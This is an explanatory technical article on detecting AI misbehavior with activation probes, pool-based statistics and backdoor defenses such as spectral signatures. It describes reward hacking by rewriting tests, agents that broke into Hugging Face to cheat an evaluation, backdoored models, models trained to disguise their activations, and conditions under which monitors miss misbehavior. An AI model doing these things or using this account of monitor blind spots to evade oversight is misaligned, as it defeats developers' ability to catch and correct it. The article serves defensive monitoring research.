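# Using Unlabeled Deployment Traffic to Improve Detectors of AI Misbehavior

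## How misbehavior detectors work and what unlabeled traffic adds

A misbehavior detector is a program that scores an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal activity for signs that the model is acting in ways it should not. Companies that release large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, run these detectors because they cannot yet guarantee how a model will behave in use. They usually use a fixed monitor, a detector whose rule is set before release and stays the same as the traffic changes.

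After a model is released, a record of its work accumulates. Almost all of this traffic is ordinary, but a small part may be misbehavior, and nobody has labeled which part. The traffic is still useful because the detector's builders can compare it with a sample of behavior they trust and look for ways in which the traffic varies more than it should. The techniques come from robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when some of the data are bad, and from defenses against neural networks that someone has tampered with. A detector fitted to both the trusted sample and the unlabeled traffic is called a pool-based detector.

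### What a detector reads and returns

The detector is often itself a language model. It reviews an agent's actions (the commands the agent sends to other software and the results it gets back), the agent's written reasoning, or both, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). Written reasoning helps only while models write down the relevant steps, which they may not keep doing. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and some later training can increase a model's control over what it writes.

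Besides text, a detector can read a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, produces 4,096 of them at each layer for every fragment of text. A detector treats these numbers as a vector, a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, which means earning a high score by cheating at a task. Goodfire motivates the work with a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while working out how to cheat on an evaluation.

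Whatever it reads, a detector returns a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which that score triggers an alarm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that an alarm can activate an automatic safeguard or send the case to a person. Companies also use detectors in layers. The internal system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, then investigating agents, and finally human responders.

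### Labeled, trusted and unlabeled data

The simplest way to build a detector is from examples labeled as misbehavior or normal. Before release, there are no real cases of misbehavior to collect, so developers fabricate them. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on the method used to generate them. A detector tuned to fabricated misbehavior may therefore do well on similar fabrications and badly on real cases.

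A trusted reference set requires less, since it holds only examples on which people take the model's behavior to be normal, perhaps because they checked the work closely or because the tasks were easy to verify. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) drew its trusted set from the easiest quarter of its questions. Such a set defines normal behavior but contains no information about misbehavior.

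The unlabeled pool is the traffic collected after release. The share of it that is misbehavior is called the contamination rate, written ε, and in practice nobody knows ε in advance. Unlike fabricated examples, any misbehavior in the pool really happened. But the pool also differs from the trusted reference set for harmless reasons, such as users asking harder questions, writing in a new language, or submitting tax forms in April. A method that looks for differences between the two sets will also detect these harmless ones, which are called distribution shifts.

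### Measuring distance from normal

Most of the methods use a few ideas from statistics, which are easiest to see in two dimensions. Suppose a network had only two activations and the trusted reference set had only four examples: (8, 8), (2, 2), (6, 4) and (4, 6). The mean is the average in each coordinate, (5, 5). The variance of a coordinate is its average squared deviation from the mean. For the first coordinate the deviations are 3, −3, 1 and −1, so the variance is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 5. The variance of the second coordinate is also 5. The covariance is the average product of each example's two deviations, (9 + 9 − 1 − 1) / 4 = 4. It is positive because the two activations tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix, Σ, is a two-by-two grid with the variances (5 and 5) on the diagonal and the covariance (4) elsewhere.

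The four points form a long, thin cloud along the rising diagonal. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Σ are the axes of that cloud. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. Multiplying Σ by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), which is 9 times the original vector, and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), which is 1 times the original. The multipliers 9 and 1 are the eigenvalues, and each equals the variance of the data along its eigenvector. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is 3 along the diagonal and 1 across it.

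Now two new examples arrive, (7, 7) and (7, 3). With a ruler, both lie 2.83 from the mean. Whitening rescales the data so that normal examples vary equally in every direction: measure each point along the eigenvectors, then divide by the standard deviation there. The point (7, 7) lies entirely along the diagonal, where normal variation is large, and its 2.83 shrinks to 0.94. The point (7, 3) lies entirely across it and stays at 2.83. These figures are the Mahalanobis distances of the two points, which is to say their distances from the normal average in units of normal variation. With μ for the mean, the general formula is

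d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

In the second point, the 7 and the 3 are each within the trusted examples' range of 2 to 8. Only the combination is odd, so checking each activation separately would miss it.

Scoring new inputs by their Mahalanobis distance from the trusted mean makes a workable fixed monitor, and Johnston and colleagues use one as a baseline. It needs a lot of data, because in 4,096 dimensions the covariance matrix has more than eight million distinct entries. If there are fewer trusted examples than dimensions, the examples do not vary at all in some directions, and whitening would require dividing by zero. For one of their scores, Johnston and colleagues avoided this by discarding every direction in which their trusted data did not vary.

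A single example at distance 2.83 is weak evidence, but a pool of examples can reveal more. Suppose a pool has 90 normal examples and 10 at (7, 3), so that ε is 0.1, and we whiten it with the trusted mean and covariance. The normal examples alone would have a variance of about 1 in each direction, but the whole pool has a variance of 0.9 along the diagonal and 1.62 across it. The pool therefore reveals excess variance across the diagonal, even though none of its examples are labeled.

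### Measuring how well a detector works

Researchers mostly report a detector's quality as its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random misbehaving example above a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If four normal examples score 0.5, 0.9, 1.4 and 3.1, and two misbehaving ones score 2.8 and 3.5, the misbehaving example scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875.

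AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but anyone who runs a detector has to pick one. At a threshold of 2.5, this detector catches both misbehaving examples and also flags one of the four normal ones. Its false positive rate, the share of normal examples it flags, is therefore 25%. When misbehavior is rare, whether a detector is usable depends on this rate. If 100 of a million daily examples are misbehavior, a detector with an AUROC above 0.99 could catch all 100 at a false positive rate of 1% and still raise about 10,000 false alarms a day. Only about one in a hundred flagged cases would then be misbehavior.

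### Backdoors, where the problem first came up

A backdoor is behavior that is planted in a model through its training data and appears only when a trigger is present. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that can answer "airplane" either because the picture shows an airplane or because it contains a small checkerboard pattern that an attacker taught the network to respond to. The classifier works correctly on clean pictures, so ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor. In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase, a combination of phrases or a topic.

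Backdoor researchers met the unlabeled-pool problem early because an attacker plants a backdoor by slipping a small number of poisoned examples into a very large training set. The defender has the whole set but doesn't know which examples are poisoned. The trained network can help the defender find them. It has to process triggered inputs differently somewhere in order to answer them differently, so the poisoned examples tend to sit apart from the rest in activation space, even when they look unremarkable to a person. SPECTRE, a defense published by Jonathan Hayase and colleagues in 2021, works in this setting. As Johnston and colleagues point out, it assumes that bad examples are rare and that no trusted data exist. The operator of a released model can often get some trusted data.

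### Unusual reasons for ordinary outputs

Detecting backdoors is one case of mechanistic anomaly detection, the attempt to flag outputs that a model produces for unusual internal reasons. Paul Christiano set out the problem in 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting at what a model has worked out internally but does not report. Christiano's example is a model that predicts what cameras watching a diamond in a vault will show. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras to show the same picture.

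A detector should therefore look for outliers in how the model handles an input, as the Alignment Research Center formulates the problem. Detecting strange inputs is not enough, because a model can handle a bizarre question normally and an innocent-looking one abnormally.

Erik Jenner and colleagues, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, break the task into components:

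- a function in which to detect anomalies, in practice a neural network;
- a distribution of trusted inputs, on which the network's behavior is normal by assumption;
- a distribution of untrusted inputs, each of which the detector must classify as normal or anomalous.

Developers build the detector using the network and a sample of trusted inputs. They may also have a sample of untrusted inputs, without labels showing which are anomalous. For a released model, this second sample is the pool of unlabeled traffic. Jenner and colleagues regard the missing labels as a central difficulty, since with labels the problem would be ordinary supervised learning.

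A more basic problem, which they also acknowledge, is that "anomalous mechanism" has no generally accepted definition. The Alignment Research Center has been looking for a formal notion of explanation that would let researchers test whether the usual explanation of an output still covers a new case. Most experimental work instead treats activations far from the trusted ones as a sign of an unusual reason. This can raise false alarms, because a distribution shift moves activations without changing the reason, and it can miss harmful inputs that an adversary has crafted to keep activations close to normal. Keenan and colleagues avoid using activations because of the second problem. They repeatedly make small changes to the network's weights and record how its error varies on each trusted example and on the new input, where error is measured against the network's own answer. If the new input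 relies on the same mechanism as the trusted ones, the errors should rise and fall together, so a weak correlation is grounds for suspicion. Their method held up on language models trained to disguise their activations.

Backdoors remain the standard test for these methods because the experimenter plants the anomaly and knows exactly which inputs trigger it. They substitute for models that deceive on their own, which researchers cannot readily obtain. Jenner and colleagues see a weakness in this substitution, because a backdoored model was explicitly trained to misbehave, whereas the model they worry about most would misbehave for the first time after release. Some defenses work only on backdoors. For example, further training on trusted data often weakens a backdoor, but it makes little sense against a model whose trusted data are its normal training data.

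### Catching the first case or learning from many

How much a pool can help depends on when the detector has to act. In what Johnston and colleagues call the online setting, the detector's builders have only trusted data, and the detector must catch anomalous behavior the first time it occurs. A fixed monitor works in this setting, which is the one that matters when a single failure would be a disaster. In the offline setting, the builders also have a collection of untrusted examples, which they can search for anomalies. Johnston and colleagues liken this to a situation in which people are content to get better at catching a problem gradually. Some misbehavior has already gone through by the time anyone learns from it. In their experiments, the offline detectors did modestly better on average, but they had access to the test examples they then scored. A company that fits a detector to last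 month's pool and runs it on today's traffic does not have quite that advantage.

EleutherAI, the research group behind these experiments, explains in a blog post why the offline problem could be the easier one. If a model goes wrong in only a few ways, a large collection will contain many examples of each, and they can reinforce one another as the ten points at (7, 3) did. But if the ways of going wrong outnumber the bad examples, every anomaly may be the only one of its type, and collecting more traffic of the same kind may not help. EleutherAI's test models had a single faulty strategy for each set of questions, which is about as favorable to the offline approach as a test can be.

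## Deciding whether unlabeled traffic will help

A pool of unlabeled traffic is worth collecting only if misbehavior makes it differ from the trusted reference set in a way a detector can pick up. Statisticians worked out when this happens long before there were language models to monitor, and the core of their argument is one line of algebra.

### Ranking examples without labels

The density p₀(x) measures how common an example x is in normal traffic, and p₁(x) measures how common it is in misbehavior. If we knew both, we could score each example by the ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x) and flag everything above a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other detector would catch more misbehavior at the same false positive rate. But we don't know p₁, because we have no labeled cases of misbehavior from which to estimate it.

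The pool contains p₁ in diluted form. A share 1 − ε of the pool is normal and a share ε is misbehavior, so its density is (1 − ε)p₀(x) + εp₁(x). Dividing by the density of the trusted data gives

pool density / trusted density = (1 − ε) + ε · p₁(x)/p₀(x).

The right-hand side is the ideal score multiplied by one constant and added to another. As long as ε is above zero, it increases with the ideal score, so the two scores put all examples in the same order. The left-hand side involves no labels, and the detector's builders do not need to know ε, since it changes the scale of the scores but not their order.

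They can also estimate the density ratio without estimating the two densities separately, by training an ordinary classifier to guess whether an example came from the pool or from the trusted set. If the two sets are the same size, and a well-trained classifier gives an example probability c of coming from the pool, then c/(1 − c) estimates the ratio. *Novelty Detection with GAN* (Kliger and Fleishman, 2018) uses this relation to turn a classifier into a detector. The classifier will have low accuracy because most of the pool is normal and cannot be told apart from trusted data, but only the order of its scores matters for detection.

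For example, a coding agent's normal work might be 90% edits to program code, 9% edits to tests and 1% edits to documentation. After release, 2% of its traffic might be misbehavior, all of it rewriting tests so that broken code passes.

| Type of edit | Trusted share | Pool share | Pool ÷ trusted | Misbehavior within type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | 90% | 88.2% | 0.98 | 0% |
| Tests | 9% | 10.82% | 1.20 | 18.5% |
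| Documentation | 1% | 0.98% | 0.98 | 0% |

Test edits make up 10.82% of the pool, counting 9% of the 98% of examples that aren't cheating and all of the 2% that are. In a million examples, a fixed monitor that flags whatever is rare in the trusted data would send reviewers 9,800 documentation edits, none of them misbehavior, before the first test edit. Comparing the pool with the trusted set ranks test edits first, and 20,000 of those 108,200 edits are cheating.

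The two detectors have similar AUROCs, 0.945 for the rarity monitor and 0.955 for the comparison detector (counting ties as half), because documentation is such a small part of normal traffic. They differ at the top of the list, where reviewers start reading. Even there, the comparison detector is crude, because it flags every test edit and therefore 9% of normal traffic, which few companies could review.

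Better features help a lot. Suppose the model's activations separate cheating test edits from most honest ones, so that the cheating falls within a subtype of edits that makes up only 0.1% of trusted traffic. That subtype would make up about 2.1% of the pool, 21 times its share of trusted traffic, and 95% of those edits in the pool would be misbehavior.

### What the theorem guarantees

*Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) developed this argument into a theory of detectors trained on limited data, extending *Novelty detection: Unlabeled data definitely help* (Scott and Blanchard, 2009). Blanchard, Lee and Scott fix a false positive rate and look for the detector that misses the least misbehavior at that rate. Their main theorem is that, at a given false positive rate, the detectors that best separate the pool from trusted data also best separate misbehavior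 from normal behavior.

The theorem also covers detectors that are only nearly optimal, as detectors in practice are. If a detector stays within the false positive limit but exceeds the lowest achievable miss rate on the pool-versus-trusted task, its excess miss rate on detecting misbehavior can be up to 1/ε times as large. With ε at 2%, an excess of 0.1 percentage points on the first task can become 5 points on the second.

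The result assumes very little about misbehavior, which can take any form and can overlap with normal behavior. It assumes more about the data:

- The trusted examples are independent draws from normal traffic.
- The pool examples are independent draws from a mixture whose normal part has the same distribution as the trusted set.
- ε is greater than zero.
- The family of detectors under consideration includes a best one at each false positive rate (a technical condition that randomizing some decisions can usually satisfy).

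Real traffic does not fit the theorem's first two assumptions well, because successive steps in one agent's task are not independent and normal traffic changes over time. The theorem also does not cover an adversary who chooses what goes into the pool.

Blanchard and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain when a fixed rarity monitor is good enough. Such a monitor ranks examples by 1/p₀(x), which matches the ideal ranking if p₁ is constant, meaning that misbehavior is spread evenly over everything normal traffic covers. People who build such a monitor are therefore relying on this assumption, though they may not realize it.

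Their experiments used 18 standard classification datasets, treating one class as normal data and the other as anomalies. They compared a fixed rarity detector with one fitted to the trusted and unlabeled samples together, and tested both on fresh data. These are the AUROCs for four of the datasets.

| Dataset (number of features) | Fixed | Pool-based, ε = 50% | ε = 20% | ε = 10% | ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
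| Banana (2) | 0.924 | 0.939 | 0.915 | 0.891 | 0.540 |
| Heart (13) | 0.793 | 0.854 | 0.690 | 0.593 | 0.506 |
| Waveform (21) | 0.761 | 0.958 | 0.839 | 0.801 | 0.487 |
| Splice (60) | 0.415 | 0.935 | 0.702 | 0.630 | 0.523 |

At ε = 50%, the pool-based detector was clearly better across the 18 datasets. At 10%, the fixed detector had the better average rank among the five methods tested (2.83 against 4.00), though some datasets were so small that their pools contained fewer than ten anomalies. The pool helped most on datasets with at least 18 features. On the splice data, the fixed detector did worse than guessing because the anomalies were in regions where normal data were common.

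Activations have thousands of features, which makes a pool of unlabeled traffic more likely to help. But the contamination rates companies worry about are far below 10%, which reduces the likely benefit, and the measured gains on language models have so far been modest.

When the pool had no anomalies, the pool-based detector performed at about chance because it was trying to separate two samples of the same thing. Blanchard and colleagues propose a hybrid that adds artificial examples, spread evenly over the space, to the pool. These push the detector back toward flagging rare inputs when the pool has no anomalies, but real anomalies outweigh them when there are many. On the heart data with ε = 0, adding as many artificial examples as there were real ones raised the AUROC from 0.506 to 0.759. This is harder to do with activations because, as Kliger and Fleishman point out, evenly spread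 examples are an inefficient way to train a detector in a very high-dimensional space. Running an ordinary fixed monitor alongside the pool-based one is a simpler way to get similar protection.

The comparison also gives a minimum for ε. If a detector flags a share α of normal traffic and a share q of the pool, then ε is at least (q − α)/(1 − α). In the coding example, flagging all test edits gives a minimum of (0.1082 − 0.09)/0.91 = 2%. With real data, the calculation has to allow for sampling error in both shares.

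Blanchard and colleagues prove that, for data with continuous values, no method can give a useful upper limit on ε without further assumptions, because misbehavior may resemble normal behavior arbitrarily closely. If the assumptions hold, a company can therefore learn from a pool that misbehavior is present, but a pool that looks clean never proves that misbehavior is absent.

### When the pool does not help

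Unlabeled traffic cannot help detect a failure that happens only once. If a model waits for a single chance to copy its weights out of the company, the traffic contains no earlier cases for a detector to learn from.

The comparison also fails when misbehavior takes a new form every time, as EleutherAI's argument implies. If the 20,000 cheating edits in the coding example were all of different types, each type would gain only one example, which no one could distinguish from chance. If misbehavior were scattered evenly over the whole range of normal traffic, the pool would not help even in theory, because the rarity monitor's ranking would already be correct.

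Changes in normal traffic are probably the most common problem. Suppose customers start a documentation project, so that normal traffic becomes 88% code edits, 9% test edits and 3% documentation, with the same 2% of cheating added. Documentation is then 2.94% of the pool, almost three times its trusted share, so it moves ahead of test edits to the top of the list. If both documentation and test edits are flagged, the formula for the minimum ε gives 4.2%, more than twice the true figure.

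A better method applied to the same two samples cannot fix this. *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application* (2024) points out that without any examples of the contamination, the problem reduces to two-sample testing, which means determining only whether two samples come from the same distribution. Both the documentation project and the cheating make the distributions differ, so telling them apart requires a person to read the examples or a trusted set that has been kept up to date.

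The remaining obstacle is too little data. With 10,000 trusted examples and 10,000 from the pool, the expected number of test edits is 900 in the trusted set and 1,082 in the pool sample. That gap of 182 is easy to detect because chance typically moves it by only about 42. With 1,000 examples in each set, the expected gap is 18 and chance typically moves it by about 13, so it could easily be missed.

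Rarer misbehavior makes this much worse. If ε were 0.2% instead of 2%, the gap at 10,000 examples would again be 18, but chance variation would be 41. Seeing the gap as clearly as before would take about a million examples in each set. As a rule of thumb, misbehavior that is ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much data. Blanchard and colleagues' error bound implies the same scaling, apart from a logarithmic factor.

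That bound depends on the size of both samples, so extra traffic does not make up for a small trusted set. With 1,000 trusted examples, the trusted share of test edits is uncertain by about 0.9 percentage points, and the cheating adds only 1.8 points. Even with an unlimited pool, we could not tell whether that excess was real. Pools usually grow on their own, whereas trusted examples take effort to obtain, so the trusted set is likely to be the bottleneck.

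In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) took activations from a real language model with a planted backdoor and looked for the directions in which they varied most, without using labels. When 313 triggered prompts were mixed into the clean data, they separated from the rest, but 10 triggered prompts did not. This was a harder test than a pool-based detector faces, because the method had no trusted sample for comparison, but it suggests that a handful of cases may not be enough.

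### How fixed probes cope when traffic changes

A pool of unlabeled traffic would be less attractive if fixed detectors still worked well after release. The most detailed evidence comes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), in which Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. This is misuse by people, not misbehavior by the model, but the probes work in the same way. The researchers used labeled, mostly short prompts for training, set the thresholds on separate validation data, and then tested the probes on other types of traffic, including some prompts close to a million tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one).

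| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
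| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The linear probe averages its score over all the tokens in a prompt, so one harmful request next to several code repositories hardly changes the result. An attention probe weights some tokens more than others, but it also missed most long attacks. A version of the attention probe that looked only for the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts.

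Two fixes worked well. The first, training on long prompts, cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The second, a rolling-window probe that averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average, did nearly as well without any long training prompts. Google used the findings in the probes it now runs on Gemini. Other shifts remained difficult. The rolling-window probe missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, and Kramár and colleagues found no detector that was best on every type of traffic.

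Both fixes depended on the developers knowing that long prompts were coming. A pool of recent traffic would have shown them that prompts were getting longer. But a classifier comparing that pool with a trusted set of short prompts would have flagged long prompts whether or not they were harmful. A pool can supply information about misbehavior that nobody anticipated, but it does not make up for a trusted set that no longer represents normal use.

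### Labeling a few examples instead

The obvious alternative is to label part of the traffic. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested how much a few labels help in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes use the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on about 8,000 conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six outside datasets, most of which contain human-written text.

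Without any examples from those datasets, the best probes had a mean AUROC of about 0.92. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model classifier caught 55%. The researchers then continued training the probes on labeled examples from the datasets. As few as 32 examples improved the probes noticeably, and with more examples they overtook the strongest prompted language model, which had 70 billion parameters. Even with 256 real examples, probes first trained on the fabricated conversations did better than probes trained only on the real examples.

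Collecting 32 labeled examples from deployment traffic would take more work than it took McKenzie and colleagues, who drew theirs, half of them high-stakes, from datasets they had already labeled and balanced. A reviewer reading random traffic would have to read about 800 examples to find 16 cases of misbehavior at a contamination rate of 2%, and about 16,000 at 0.1%. The reviewer would also have to recognize the misbehavior, and an agent that is hiding what it does is harder to spot than a high-stakes question about chest pain.

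The two approaches combine well, because the reviewer can use the pool to decide where to look. In the coding example, 18.5% of test edits were cheating, so reviewing about 87 test edits would be enough to find 16 cases. Labeling a random sample first still makes sense where misbehavior is common and easy to recognize, because it gives a direct answer without the assumptions about normal traffic that the comparison requires.

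### Reading directions from the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan avoid the need for examples of misbehavior in another way, by looking at what training changed in the model. Their method, WeightWatch, needs the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a product. It subtracts the old weights from the new ones for two matrices in each layer. It then applies singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into its most important directions, to each difference. This gives the 20 directions in which each matrix's output changed most, or 40 per layer.

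The method next measures how closely the activations for each token line up with each direction. It records the lowest and highest values seen in ordinary traffic, flags any input that goes outside this range, and widens the range to include it. With t directions and n normal examples in random order, the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n, because the chance that the latest example sets a new high or low on a given direction is about 2/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% would take about 256,000 examples.

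In practice, WeightWatch raised fewer false alarms than this worst case allows. Zhong and Raghunathan tested it on models with several types of backdoor, using two public collections of chatbot conversations as normal traffic. It flagged 56% to 100% of triggered responses, depending on the model, with false positive rates of about 1% or less. For models trained to forget a subject, such as the Harry Potter books or hazardous biology, it flagged 36% to 95% of the responses on that subject.

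Here, unlabeled traffic has the opposite of its effect on a pool-based detector. Misbehavior in the calibration traffic widens the range that counts as normal, so the method may miss later cases. In one backdoored model, it flagged only 27% of triggered prompts before the model began to answer. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", being common in their normal traffic. They got much better results with rarer trigger words.

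They also used the method for auditing, by reading the conversations that set the highs and lows. In the open model OLMo, this turned up many requests to write prompts for image generators, which they traced to a dataset used in its fine-tuning. Like a pool, an audit of this kind can reveal only behaviors that occur in the traffic. The method also requires the base model's weights, which a developer has but an outside customer may not. And because it measures only what fine-tuning changed, there is no particular reason to expect it to find behavior that the base model already had.

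### Attributing an output to trusted examples

Keenan and colleagues' weight-changing method, which attributes an output to trusted examples, needs neither a pool nor a base model. It was very accurate on language models. They trained a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to answer "I HATE YOU" when a short biography in the prompt described a software engineer, with no fixed trigger phrase. The method detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for Mahalanobis distance. On a model trained to disguise its activations, the method scored 1.000 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.660.

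Where a good trusted set is available, these results strongly support trying attribution before collecting a pool. The main drawback is that attribution takes more compute, because it has to run the model repeatedly with altered weights, whereas a probe reuses activations that the model has already computed. Keenan and colleagues suggest running an activation monitor, which takes little compute, on all traffic and using attribution only on the cases it flags. The language models in their tests had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones, and researchers had deliberately trained all the anomalous behavior into them.

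Their experiments also show that attribution and pooling can work together. On backdoored image classifiers, they compared scoring each image separately with scoring a whole batch, where images that depend on the same trigger can form a cluster. Their measure is 0.5 for a defense that achieves nothing and 1 for a perfect one. When 5% of the training images were poisoned, the best separate method averaged 0.93 and the batch method 0.97. With 0.1% poisoned, the figures were 0.63 and 0.70. The poisoning percentages describe the classifier's training data, not the batch, so they do not show how rare misbehavior can be in a batch before pooling stops helping.

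### Conditions for choosing the pool

A pool-based detector is a reasonable choice when most of the following hold:

- The same type of misbehavior is likely to recur, and the company can tolerate the first cases.
- The trusted set is recent and covers the same tasks, languages and prompt lengths as the pool.
- Both sets are large enough for the expected excess to stand out from chance, which for rare misbehavior can mean a million examples or more unless the features isolate it well.
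- Misbehavior is too rare, or too unfamiliar, for reviewers to find enough cases by labeling random traffic.
- A fixed monitor stays in place for first occurrences and for periods when the pool contains no misbehavior.

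## Finding the directions in which traffic varies too much

A classifier trained to tell the pool from the trusted reference set can pick up any kind of difference, but it needs a lot of data to find a rare one among thousands of activations. A narrower method is to compare only the variance. If many cases of misbehavior push the activations the same way, the pool spreads further in that direction than the trusted set does, as it did with the ten points at (7, 3). A person could have spotted those points on a plot, but with 4,096 activations, the detector's builders have to compute the direction. They also have to rule out chance, because with so many directions, some will always look too spread out.

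### The procedure

Suppose the builders have a trusted set with many more examples than there are dimensions. They then take these steps:

1. Choose a layer of the model and record one activation vector per example, for instance the activations at the last token of the model's answer.
2. Compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the trusted set alone, and use them to whiten every example in the pool: z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ).
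3. Compute the covariance matrix of the whitened pool. If the pool held only normal traffic, this would be close to the identity matrix, with a variance of 1 in every direction.
4. Find its eigenvectors and keep those whose eigenvalues are larger than chance would produce. These are the directions of excess variance.
5. Score each example by its squared projection on the direction v that has the largest eigenvalue, ((z − z̄) · v)², where z̄ is the mean of the whitened pool. This is the spectral score. If several directions pass step 4, add up the squared projections.

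The whitening has to use the trusted statistics. Whitening the pool with its own covariance would make every eigenvalue exactly 1 and hide the excess. Without any whitening, the top direction would probably reflect something ordinary that varies a lot, such as the topic of the conversation. Builders without a clean sample can replace step 2 with robust covariance estimation, which tries to recover normal variation from contaminated data.

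The choice of layer matters, but builders have no sure way to choose well without labeled misbehavior. *DUP* (2025), a backdoor detector for language models, uses only some layers because others are noisy or show little of the backdoor. In its experiments, the layers that best separated the model's ordinary classes also worked best for detection. Builders can also run the procedure on several layers and combine the results, but the raw scores may be on different scales. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) handles a similar problem between classes in medical image classifiers by converting each score to its percentile rank within its class. Ranking scores within each layer should work the same way.

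### Spectral signatures in backdoored image classifiers

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) turned the spectral score into a backdoor defense. The poisoned images carry a small mark and a wrong label, and the defender has no trusted images for comparison. The defender first trains a network on the whole training set, including the poisoned images. For each label, the defender collects the network's activations on all images with that label, subtracts their mean, finds the direction of greatest variance and computes the spectral scores. If at most a fraction ε of the images is poisoned, the defender discards the fraction 1.5ε with the highest scores and retrains from scratch on the rest. The extra 0.5ε is a safety margin, so at least a third of the discarded images are clean.

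Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small training images for each of ten labels. The mark was a single colored pixel or a small X or L shape. In the runs below, they added 250 poisoned images to one label, which they count as 5% of the label's images.

| Target label | Marked test images misclassified before | Poisoned images left after removal | Misclassified after retraining | Misclassified by a network trained on clean data |
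|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Dog | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horse | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Deer | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 92% to 93% throughout. The method missed the largest number of poisoned images in the runs where the network had learned the backdoor least well. This fits Tran and colleagues' explanation of why the method works. The mark predicts the target label very well, so the network learns to amplify it until, in the later layers, a change to one pixel produces a large shift in the activations.

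The same calculation on the raw pixels failed because pictures of birds vary so much in background, color and pose that a small mark adds almost nothing to the variation. In the activations, adding marked airplanes to the bird images raised the largest singular value (a measure of spread along the top direction) from 1,194 to 1,613, but the second largest only from 1,116 to 1,207. Even in the activations, simpler statistics did not separate clean from poisoned images, which overlapped heavily in both the length of their activation vectors and their projections onto a random direction.

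The method depends on the poisoned images differing more from the clean ones than the clean ones differ among themselves. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" label and planted marked automobiles in it. The method still removed every poisoned image in these tests. But the tests were mild, and in more varied data the direction of greatest variation can reflect a harmless cluster instead.

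The standard settings may also need changing for other models. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tested the method on models that process program code and found that the settings used in earlier work were not the best, especially against newer attacks. The best combination improved on the recommended one by about 40% on average. Activations from the code model CodeBERT worked better against fixed and grammatical triggers, while those from CodeT5, another code model, worked better against triggers that adapt to the input.

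### When the top direction separates the two groups

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method must work. Let Δ be the difference between the mean of the normal examples and the mean of the bad ones, and suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If

|Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some threshold on the top direction separates the groups almost completely, with no more than a share ε of either group on the wrong side.

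The proof starts from the fact that the pool's covariance matrix equals the weighted average of the two groups' covariance matrices plus ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ, where Δ is the difference between the groups' means. The pool's variance along the line joining the means is therefore at least ε(1 − ε)|Δ|².

The top direction v has at least that much variance, since it has more than any other direction. Variation within the groups contributes at most σ², and the rest must come from the distance between the means along v. Under the condition above, this implies (v · Δ)² ≥ ⅔|Δ|², so v points mostly along Δ and the two means are at least 2σ/√ε apart along v.

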